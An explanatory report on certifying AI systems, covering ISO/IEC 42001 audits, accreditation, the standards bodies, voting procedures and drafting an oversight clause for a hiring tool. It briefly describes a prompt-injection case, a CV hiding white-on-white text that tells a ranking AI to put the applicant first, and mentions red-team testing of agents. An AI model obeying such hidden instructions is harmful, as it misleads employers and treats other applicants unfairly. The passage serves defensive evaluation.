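# Certification of AI Systems for Safety and the Role of Standards Bodies

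## What is certification, and who does what in it?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, service, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Buyers of electrical appliances, aircraft parts and organic food have relied on it for decades. AI companies began to obtain certificates only in 2024. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the holders by the second half of 2026 included AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. All six are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI.

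Three kinds of organisation are involved in certification. Standards bodies write the requirements. Certification bodies assess applicants against those requirements and issue certificates. Accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies.

### Why buyers and regulators want certificates

A company that builds an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and what worried the engineers before release. A hospital or bank that buys the system sees a sales presentation and perhaps a trial account. Economists call this gap asymmetric information. George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* used the example of used cars to explain how such a gap can affect a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer a price between what the two are worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality on offer falls,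 which lowers the price further. Akerlof counted guarantees, brand names and licensing among the remedies. Certification works in much the same way, because someone with access that the buyer lacks examines the system and reports what they find.

Too few experts understand both AI and certification for governments to oversee the field well, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of researchers, auditors and companies convened partly by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Regulators that accept certificates can leave much of the routine checking to private firms, but they still need enough expertise to know whether those firms do the job properly.

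The requirement behind a certificate determines how much of the gap the certificate closes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report criticised early AI management standards for describing how an organisation should make and carry out decisions without giving clear direction on whether those decisions should aim at safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. An auditor can find that an organisation fully meets such a standard while the buyer still does not know what they most wanted to know. The working group argued that governments have to set the objectives, because a standards committee lacks both the mandate and the legitimacy to decide what society expects of AI.

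The group also pointed out that certification bodies have to pay for schemes, tools and training before they earn anything, and applicants have to put their records in order before an auditor can use them. Neither will spend the money unless customers or governments look likely to ask for the certificate. The group therefore wanted governments, and private organisations with large procurement budgets, to create the early demand.

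### What the words mean

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines the field's terms. The broadest is *conformity assessment*, which means any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements. The requirements may come from a law, a contract or a *standard*. A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements, test methods or guidance for common use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory.

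*Testing* means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory can test a face-recognition system by running it on a fixed collection of photographs and counting the false matches. *Inspection* means examining a thing and judging whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. *Auditing* means gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far requirements are met. Products can be audited, but AI audits have mostly been of organisations, where auditors review policies and records and interview staff.

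ISO/IEC also distinguishes *verification* from *validation*. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, for example that a model refused a given share of harmful requests in last month's trial. Validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, for example that the model will suit a hospital's emergency department. Much of what a buyer or regulator wants to know about an AI system's safety concerns future use, so under these definitions it can only be confirmed as plausible.

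Once the evidence is in, someone reviews it, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met, and issues a formal statement. Issuing that statement is called *attestation*. It is a *declaration* if the maker issues it and a *certification* if an independent third party does. *Accreditation* is also a third-party attestation, but it covers the assessor. It formally demonstrates that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. A software company that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO 42001" has probably confused accreditation with certification. The company has a certificate, and its certification body may have an accreditation. ISO/IEC notes that none of these statements is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

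### Assessment by the maker, the customer and an outsider

The dictionary classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. In a *first-party* assessment, the maker or provider does the assessing, as when an AI developer tests its own model before release. An outside firm's work also counts as first-party if the firm acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. For example, a contractor that attacks a model to the developer's instructions is doing first-party work, even if the contractor's name is on the report.

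First-party assessment, in which a manufacturer checks its own product, can have full legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on how conformity assessment applies to AI, gives the example of radio equipment. Under European law, a manufacturer that uses the European standards written to support the radio rules can check its own products without an outside assessor.

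In a *second-party* assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result. A simple example is a bank that audits its software supplier before signing a contract. ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations, government purchasing offices and regulators that enforce consumer protection law as second parties, because they represent users.

A *third-party* assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being assessed. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control, which is different from impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome. A certification body that no AI company owns is independent of AI companies, but it may still want to keep a good client. This risk is ordinary because applicants choose their own certification body, which ISO advises them to do after evaluating several, and pay its fees. Accreditation is partly a check on how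 that relationship affects the auditor's judgement.

### The organisations that write the requirements

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947 and based in Geneva, is made up of the national standards bodies of more than 170 countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also in Geneva, covers electrical and electronic technology. The two work together on information technology, and their joint committee on AI is known as SC 42.

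CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has its secretariat at Danish Standards and writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third European standards organisation that EU law recognises. It works on telecommunications and, more recently, on the security of AI systems.

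The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Its standards arm is best known for Wi-Fi and has also written standards on AI ethics. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, but companies can join its technical work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It brings experts together, does measurement research and publishes guidance, but it does not certify AI systems or the companies that make them. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and CEPA points out that the framework has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

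### One certificate from start to finish

In November 2024, AWS became the first major cloud provider to announce an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

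SC 42 drafted the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. ISO does write the rules for certifiers, through its committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, which prepares the ISO/IEC 17000 series. iTeh Standards' *ISO/CASCO* page lists 83 published standards from that committee.

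Schellman Compliance, the American certification body AWS chose, carried out the assessment. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify how an organisation runs its processes. A newer document, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology* (2025), adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. It was still a draft when AWS received its certificate, so certification bodies issued the first AI certificates before these additional requirements were final.

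A certificate of this kind is valid for a limited time. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere runs for three years, from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. A-LIGN, the certification body, owns the certificate and monitors the client throughout the term. In this monitoring, called surveillance, the certification body repeats parts of the assessment at intervals. If the client no longer meets the requirements, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. AWS had its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and the auditors reported no findings.

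The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman. An accreditation body examines a certification body much as the certification body examines a company, and it does so against the standard that governs the certification body's work, in this case ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation covers specific kinds of audit, so a body accredited for quality management audits is not automatically accredited for AI management audits. National accreditation bodies began accrediting for AI at different times. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited its first body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, according to CEPA. That was more than a year after AWS received its certificate.

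ANAB is itself evaluated by other accreditation bodies, under the rules in ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another through an international network, and no higher authority oversees them. Since 1 January 2026 that network has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older organisations, according to its document for regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Members that pass the evaluation sign an arrangement to treat each other's accredited results as technically equivalent, which UKAS sums up as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The German accreditation body DAkkS is more guarded and says that a foreign certificate gains recognition only where a law or a contract refers to the arrangement.

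ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies because the AWS certificate concerns an organisation's management. Other objects and activities bring in other parts of the series:

| Document | Whom it governs |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies (new edition, March 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify persons (new edition, April 2026) |
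| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services |

European accreditation bodies arrange these rules in five numbered levels, and the numbers are common in technical documents. According to CEN-CENELEC, level 5 contains the requirements for the product or organisation being assessed, such as an AI developer. Level 4 contains the special rules for assessing a particular subject (e.g. ISO/IEC 42006), and level 3 contains the general rules for the assessor (e.g. ISO/IEC 17021-1 or 17065). Level 2 is the type of activity, such as testing or certification, and level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011.

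The choice at level 3 matters for AI. The CEN-CENELEC report identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the product document, as the preferred basis when a third party assesses a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. But it also explains why European assessors of medical software long insisted on examining the manufacturer's whole quality system. Nobody can test software exhaustively, AI systems included, so these assessors wanted to see how the manufacturer developed the product and monitored it after sale.

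Accreditation is optional for certification bodies unless a law or a customer demands it. ISO cautions that a body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable, but a buyer who receives a certificate from such a body has no outside confirmation that its auditors were competent or impartial. The buyer can check whether a certificate is accredited by asking the certification body or the accreditation body, or by searching IAF CertSearch, a global database of accredited certificates.

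## What exactly does an AI certificate cover?

The certificate that AWS obtained in 2024 covers how Amazon manages four AI services. It does not state how often Transcribe gets a word wrong or how accurately Textract reads an invoice. A customer who wants such figures needs a certificate with a different *object*, ISO/IEC's term for what the requirements apply to. In AI certification, the object can be an organisation, an AI system meant for a stated use, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, or a person such as an auditor.

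| Object | What the assessor examines | What the certificate states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The organisation manages its AI work as a standard requires | How well any one product performs |
| AI system for a stated use | Design documents, data and test results | The named system met set requirements for that use | Other uses, later versions and untested properties |
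| General-purpose model | The model's output on chosen tasks, sometimes under attack | The named version reached set results on those tasks | Products built on the model, and tasks nobody tried |
| Person | Training, experience and usually an exam | The person has shown the required competence | The quality of the person's later work |

The certificates that OpenAI and Anthropic hold each cover an organisation. CEPA points out that the certificates do not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent anyone from misusing Claude.

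### What a company must do under ISO/IEC 42001

Any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001, whatever its size, according to SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program can seek a certificate, and so can the company that wrote the program. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, in the same order as in ISO's standards for quality management and information security:

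- **Clause 4, context:** the company works out what it does with AI, whom this affects and which activities its management system will cover.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the company assesses risks, chooses measures against them, sets objectives and plans how to assess the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and society.
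- **Clause 7, support:** it provides the staff, skills and documents that the work needs.
- **Clause 8, operation:** it carries out the plans, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something important changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it monitors results, audits itself and reports to senior managers.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects failures and looks for their causes.

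An annex lists 38 *controls*, or measures for dealing with risk. They fall into nine groups: policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and other people, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control covers records of where data came from, and another covers logs of what a system did.

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares the list with its own risks and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out the rest. Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone which ones apply.

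ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no maximum error rate and requires no particular measure of fairness. The company sets its own criteria, and the auditor checks whether it set them properly and follows them. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) describes the standard as an organisation-wide framework, unlike the European standard EN 18286, which covers quality management for particular products.

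The wording of the scope matters. *Certificate No. 450027* (2026), issued by the certification body LL-C to the Danish company Auditdata, covers the company's use of AI in consulting, in internal processes, and "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products". A customer asking about an AI feature in an Auditdata product would have to ask whether this wording includes it. The certificate refers to version 02 of the statement of applicability, so the customer knows which document to request.

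### The audit in two stages, and the visits afterwards

The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, discuss the scope and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. A company that has never audited itself, for instance, is probably not ready.

In stage 2, the auditors compare the documents with what people do. They might pick a recent software release, ask for the risk assessment that the company's rules require, and interview the engineer who approved it. They work from samples, so a certificate does not mean an auditor looked at every AI system within its scope.

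The auditors record each unmet requirement as a *nonconformity*. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the company must correct it before receiving a certificate. For a minor one, the company only needs a credible plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, and the first has to take place within 12 months of the certification decision. They are shorter than the original audit and cover complaints, changes, the company's internal audits and what it did about earlier findings. A fuller recertification audit takes place before the three-year certificate expires. LL-C finished its on-site audit of Auditdata on 2 April 2026, made its decision a week later, and has to carry out the first surveillance audit by 9 April 2027.

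An AI product can change many times in the year between audits. The auditors later check whether the company followed its procedure for changes, but they do not approve each new version.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

A certifier could undermine all this by sending an auditor who does not understand AI, or by auditing its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses both problems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It requires auditors to have an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training, and experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits within the past five years.

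One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for someone who may have to judge how a developer tests a language model. ISO/IEC address this partly by setting requirements for the team as a whole. Together, its members must know the technology and the client's industry, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

Experienced auditors were also scarce at first. Team leaders are supposed to have learned under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, a new team leader can substitute three information security audits for the AI audits otherwise required. A certificate from 2026 may therefore come from a team whose leader had little experience of auditing AI management.

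The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It can teach public courses if it gives only generic information. ISO/IEC also forbid it to outsource the certification work and require it to have insurance in proportion to the client's turnover. This insurance covers failures in certification and is separate from liability for the client's product.

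Certifiers partly negotiate their access to evidence with the client. Before the audit, the certifier asks which records, such as source code or raw data, the client will withhold as confidential. If it cannot audit the management system adequately without them, the audit must wait until the client grants access. But the certifier may decide that it does not need the code, so a buyer cannot assume that the auditors saw it.

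Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company can advertise that its management system is certified, but it cannot put an ISO/IEC 42001 mark on a product such as its chatbot.

### Accreditation in Britain and the number of certificates

CEPA dates BSI's British accreditation to January 2026, which seems slightly late. BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025, while the trade association BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) appeared on 27 January. BSI also holds an accreditation from the Dutch body RvA. In its November announcement, BSI mentioned fears of a "wild west" of unaccredited audit providers, a concern in which it has a commercial interest because it offers an accredited service.

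BSI took part in a pilot in which UKAS observed certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. The first group had seven certification bodies, and another 12 were applying. The seven included Schellman, which had certified AWS, and ISOQAR, which had been accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

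Nobody keeps an official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) repeats an industry estimate of roughly 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, and ISMS.online put the number below 500 early that year. Both companies sell products or training related to the standard, and neither gives a method that outsiders could check, though their figures agree on the order of magnitude. For comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

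Far more organisations are interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In BSI's research from October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. A company can follow it without paying for an audit, so "aligned with ISO 42001" on a website is only the company's own claim.

### Schemes that examine the AI system

The facial recognition company Corsight holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* reports that the company later had BSI evaluate its Face Intelligence software through a separate service that audits algorithms and tests datasets. The second evaluation gave customers information about the software's behavior that the management certificate could not provide.

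BSI has since added to these services. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported three schemes in October 2026, covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and product risk management. Biometric systems identify or classify people by features such as their faces. BSI is accredited to assess three kinds under the EU's AI Act: systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people by physical or behavioural attributes. The product risk management scheme seems closer to ISO/IEC 42001, since risk management is a process, but it concerns the risks of a product rather than all of a company's AI work.

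The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* is an ethics programme with four sets of criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An organisation can have an AI system assessed against them, and professionals can earn a separate certificate. The assessment itself covers bias, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company decides how to deal with it. Accuracy and resistance to attack are not among the four headings, so a buyer who cares about those needs other evidence.

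Germany has a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI systems. According to VDE's *MISSION KI* (2025), a group of German partners presented it in November 2025, along with an online portal to help companies test against it.

AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents, systems that use tools such as email or a customer database to carry out tasks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by tricking it into revealing a customer's data. Testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months, so the tests keep up with a changing product better than a yearly audit.

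The start-up also arranges insurance for agents. Insurers lose money when the agents they cover cause damage, so they have a reason to want demanding tests. But the start-up needs companies to pass, and it writes the standard itself, without the national delegations and formal votes used to produce an ISO/IEC document.

### Certificates for models and for people

A general-purpose model is hard to certify because it has no single intended use. It can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and a test of one ability may reveal little about another. A certificate could still state that a named version refused a certain share of harmful requests in a particular test. But a company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, data and tools, any of which can change that result.

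TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, has called for independent bodies to examine the safety of powerful models before they are allowed on the market. Its members would be candidates for that work, although auditing the developers of the most capable models raises its own problems.

Certificates for people are more conventional. In August 2026, UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify lead implementers and lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, according to PECB (2026). Implementers help companies set up their management systems, and auditors check those systems. An employer can infer that a certificate holder met PECB's requirements for knowledge and experience, but the holder cannot issue certificates to companies.

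### The draft guide for designing schemes

Anyone starting a certification scheme for AI systems has to decide what to examine, how to examine it, and how long the result stays valid. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to guide scheme owners in these decisions, so no company will be able to hold a "42007 certificate". The comment period on the draft closed on 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

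Under ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), the scheme owner first identifies the system precisely, specifying its intended use, its inputs and outputs, the components under assessment and the life cycle stages the scheme covers. The owner then selects properties to assess from a list of 25, including accuracy, fairness, robustness, security and truthfulness. This description is based on an early version from June 2024, and the committee may have changed details since.

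Early readers objected that nobody could finish assessing all 25 properties. The drafters replied that a scheme would probably use only a few. They also wanted assessors to be able to measure each property, and expected to drop any that couldn't be measured. Two schemes could both advertise "trustworthy AI" after checking entirely different properties. The draft partly guards against this confusion by suggesting that the certificate include the exact identity of the system, its intended users and uses, any unsuitable uses, and an expiry date.

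The drafters had more trouble with updates, including whether a system is still the same one after its developer repairs a fault following certification. "Not sure how to tackle this," they wrote, and suggested that scheme owners might have to state their own rule. A strict rule would force a developer to pay for a new assessment after every small repair, but a loose one would let the certificate remain in force while the system gradually became a different one.

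The boundary of an AI system can be unclear. A system may consist of several models, a database and a human reviewer, and certifiers have described such arrangements inconsistently, which makes certificates for similar products hard to compare. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741* proposes a further standard for these descriptions, because ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the object of an assessment.

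### A hiring tool from a certified company

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the development and provision of AI-based recruitment software". An employer considering the software has seen only the certificate.

| Question | The employer may infer | The employer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The company has procedures for evaluating its AI systems, and auditors sampled the records | That the tool makes few mistakes, or that anyone tried it on similar jobs and applicants |
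| Bias | The company has a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals and groups | That the tool treats men and women, or older and younger applicants, equally well |
| Security | The company has a process for finding and treating AI risks, which should include relevant security risks | That the tool can withstand an attack, or that the company meets ISO/IEC 27001 |

The gap in the first row can be large. For example, one seller might set a limit of 5% on the share of suitable applicants its tool wrongly rejects, while another sets 20%. If both test regularly, stay within their own limits and keep good records, both could pass the audit. Out of 1,000 suitable applicants, the first tool could wrongly reject 50 people and the second 200.

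To check for bias, the employer needs separate results for each group of applicants. An overall error rate of 5% could hide a rate of 3% for one group and 15% for a smaller one. For security, the employer should ask whether anyone has tested the tool on a CV with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background that tells the AI to rank the applicant first.

The employer should therefore request the statement of applicability and the latest test report. The report should name the version, kinds of job and groups of applicants tested, and should cover enough cases for the percentages to be reliable. The employer also has to examine its own conduct, because the seller's certificate does not cover what recruiters do with the ranking, such as automatically rejecting everyone in the bottom half.

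### Does a management certificate reward paperwork?

A company can produce a policy, a risk register and meeting minutes without making its product any better. Some experts who commented on the early draft of ISO/IEC 42007 went further than the Schwartz Reisman Institute's criticism of early management standards and opposed any reliance on management certificates. They wanted schemes to focus on the AI system, because a company's own objectives may fall short of what other people would accept. For example, an auditor could approve both of the imaginary sellers without asking whether a 20% limit is fair to applicants.

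Defenders of management certificates reply that processes outlast any one version of a model. If the seller replaces its ranking model in June, a test report from March no longer describes the current product, but a procedure that requires new tests before every release still applies. Sellers may benefit too. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given the company structure in managing risk, data security and privacy.

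The value of this reply depends on the procedure. If the seller's rules require a full test before each release and block the release when results fall outside a set limit, an auditor can look for releases that went ahead without a test. If the rules require only a yearly review, the process will still apply after every change of model, but it will protect few applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much of this choice to the company, and the certificate alone does not show what the company chose.

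Other commenters on the ISO/IEC draft thought that certifying both the system and the organisation behind it would provide the strongest basis for trust. The drafters called this "joint certification", a label that some disliked because many product schemes already check the maker's management. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for the combination and lets a product scheme reuse an existing management certificate to avoid repeating work.

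An employer that can get either a management certificate or an independent test, but not both, should prefer a recent independent test of the version it will use, on applicants like its own. It can then require the seller by contract to repeat the test after every major change, which provides much of the assurance a management certificate would.

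## How do standards bodies write AI requirements, and who has the say?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set their own error limits because the countries that approved it agreed to leave that choice open. Every requirement in such a standard goes through a similar process in which somebody proposes the work, experts draft the text, national bodies comment on it, and countries vote. Some participants, including some without a vote, have much more power over the text than others.

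### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook of the two organisations, divide the work into stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or committee submits a title, a scope and reasons | 12-week ballot | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five |
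| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | Several months to over a year | Agreement in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus in the committee |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks, after up to 8 for translation | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
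| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no; ISO and IEC can skip this stage if the text needs no technical changes | 8 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Review | Members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the published standard | At least every five years | A decision by the committee |

The limit on votes against is often the harder condition to meet. Suppose 40 participating members vote yes or no on an enquiry draft, and nobody else votes. Twenty-seven yes votes would meet the two-thirds rule, but the draft would fail because the 13 votes against are more than a quarter of the total. It needs at least 30 yes votes. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons do not count.

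National bodies nominate the experts in a working group, but the experts are supposed to give their own views. Most have an employer who pays for their time.

ISO's timetables allow 18, 24 or 36 months for a whole standards project, and about three years is common. For example, ISO registered the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on how AI systems log events, on 17 September 2025 and planned to open the ballot on 18 November, after translation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The ballot ran until 10 February 2026, nearly five months after ISO registered the draft.

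### The European procedure

CEN and CENELEC follow much the same order. At least five national members must commit to a new project, and all members then stop work on national standards on the same subject. The European Commission can also request standards. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and issued an amended request in 2025.

Most of the work goes into handling comments. ETUC reported that in 2025 the committee draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and the draft on quality management more than 1,100. At five minutes each, those on risk management alone would take over 100 hours of meetings. By December, the working group was also reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft.

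The finished draft goes to public enquiry, normally for 12 weeks. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without being a member of it, though ETUC warns that some national deadlines fall before the European one. The national bodies then vote. To pass, the draft needs at least 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all those voting. The population threshold prevents a large number of small countries from outvoting most of the large ones. A formal vote of about eight weeks normally follows, although in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed AI standards to skip it after a positive enquiry vote.

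National members must publish an approved European standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC impose no such duty, so a country that loses a vote there can ignore the result.

JTC 21 can also adopt an international standard. In 2025 its members accepted a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly, with 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. But the European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because of how it treats risk. ISO's management standards define risk roughly as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore drafted EN 18286 to meet the Act's quality management rules.

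### Who votes at IEEE and ETSI

IEEE and ETSI let companies vote directly, which ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC do not.

| Organisation | Who votes | What a standard needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, with one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | 55% of votes and 65% of population |
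| IEEE | Individuals, or organisations with one vote each | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% of yes and no votes in favour |
| ETSI | Members, with votes weighted by size; national bodies for European Standards | 71% of weighted votes |

Either individuals or organisations vote in an IEEE project, a choice made at the start. IEEE tries to balance the voting group so that no category of interest, such as producers or users, dominates it. Anyone who pays for membership or for a single ballot can apply to join the voting group.

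At ETSI, large companies can hold more votes than small ones. The Commission complained in 2022 that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing all stakeholders. Under a law passed that year, only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests from any of the three European standards organisations. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) counted 56 AI standards that ETSI had published or was preparing, and found that the Commission had requested none of them to support the AI Act.

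### What consensus means

A standard can have the votes it needs and still lack consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to consider all views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not need unanimity.

It falls mainly to the committee's chair and the leaders of its working groups to judge whose interests are important and when opposition counts as sustained. Suppose a trade union objects at three meetings to a clause on monitoring workers, and no national delegation supports it. The union may believe it has blocked consensus, but the chair may record the objection and move on.

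The search for agreement can also make the wording vague. If half of a group wants an error limit of 5% and the other half wants 20%, both can accept an "appropriate" limit. The company and its assessor then have to decide what is appropriate. The Commission reviews the AI standards against a checklist meant to prevent this. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible.

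### Turning human oversight into a clause

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers such oversight, along with logging and transparency. A group might, for example, have to draft an oversight requirement for software that ranks job applicants.

A draft requirement might begin with "Humans should be able to oversee the system," which gives an assessor nothing to check. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Because the draft uses "should," a company could ignore it and still conform.

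"The system shall allow the recruiter to override any recommendation" is better, because the assessor can try it. But software that hides the override eight menus deep would pass, and so would software that gives the recruiter no information for spotting a bad recommendation. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require an interface through which people can inspect the main factors in a decision, override the output and record what they decided. The group might therefore write:

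> The system shall show the applicant's CV and the factors that most lowered the applicant's rank beside each recommended rejection. It shall let the recruiter reverse the recommendation before the applicant receives a decision, and shall log every reversal. In a test, 20 trained recruiters shall each review 100 recommended rejections, of which 10 are wrong, and together shall detect at least 90% of the wrong ones.

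An assessor can check every part of this. The recruiters face 200 wrong rejections between them and may miss 20.

The clause also contains several value judgements. If the tool wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 suitable applicants, recruiters who catch 90% of the errors leave five people wrongly rejected. If they catch 60%, they leave 20. Engineers can measure how many errors recruiters catch, but that measurement can't determine how many people an employer may wrongly turn away. The group also has to decide which rejections count as wrong. If it relies on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the test will treat some unfair rejections as correct.

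Working conditions matter too, since recruiters who have five minutes for each CV will probably catch more errors than those who have 20 seconds. Yet under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard that follows the checklist can require a good screen for the recruiter, but the employer decides how much time the recruiter gets. The AI Act separately requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

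Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would put the test method in the general standard and the 90% threshold in a separate standard for recruitment, so another committee would have to choose the number.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Companies have no vote in JTC 21, but their employees can draft text, answer comments and join national delegations. A multinational with offices in several countries can often join several national committees.

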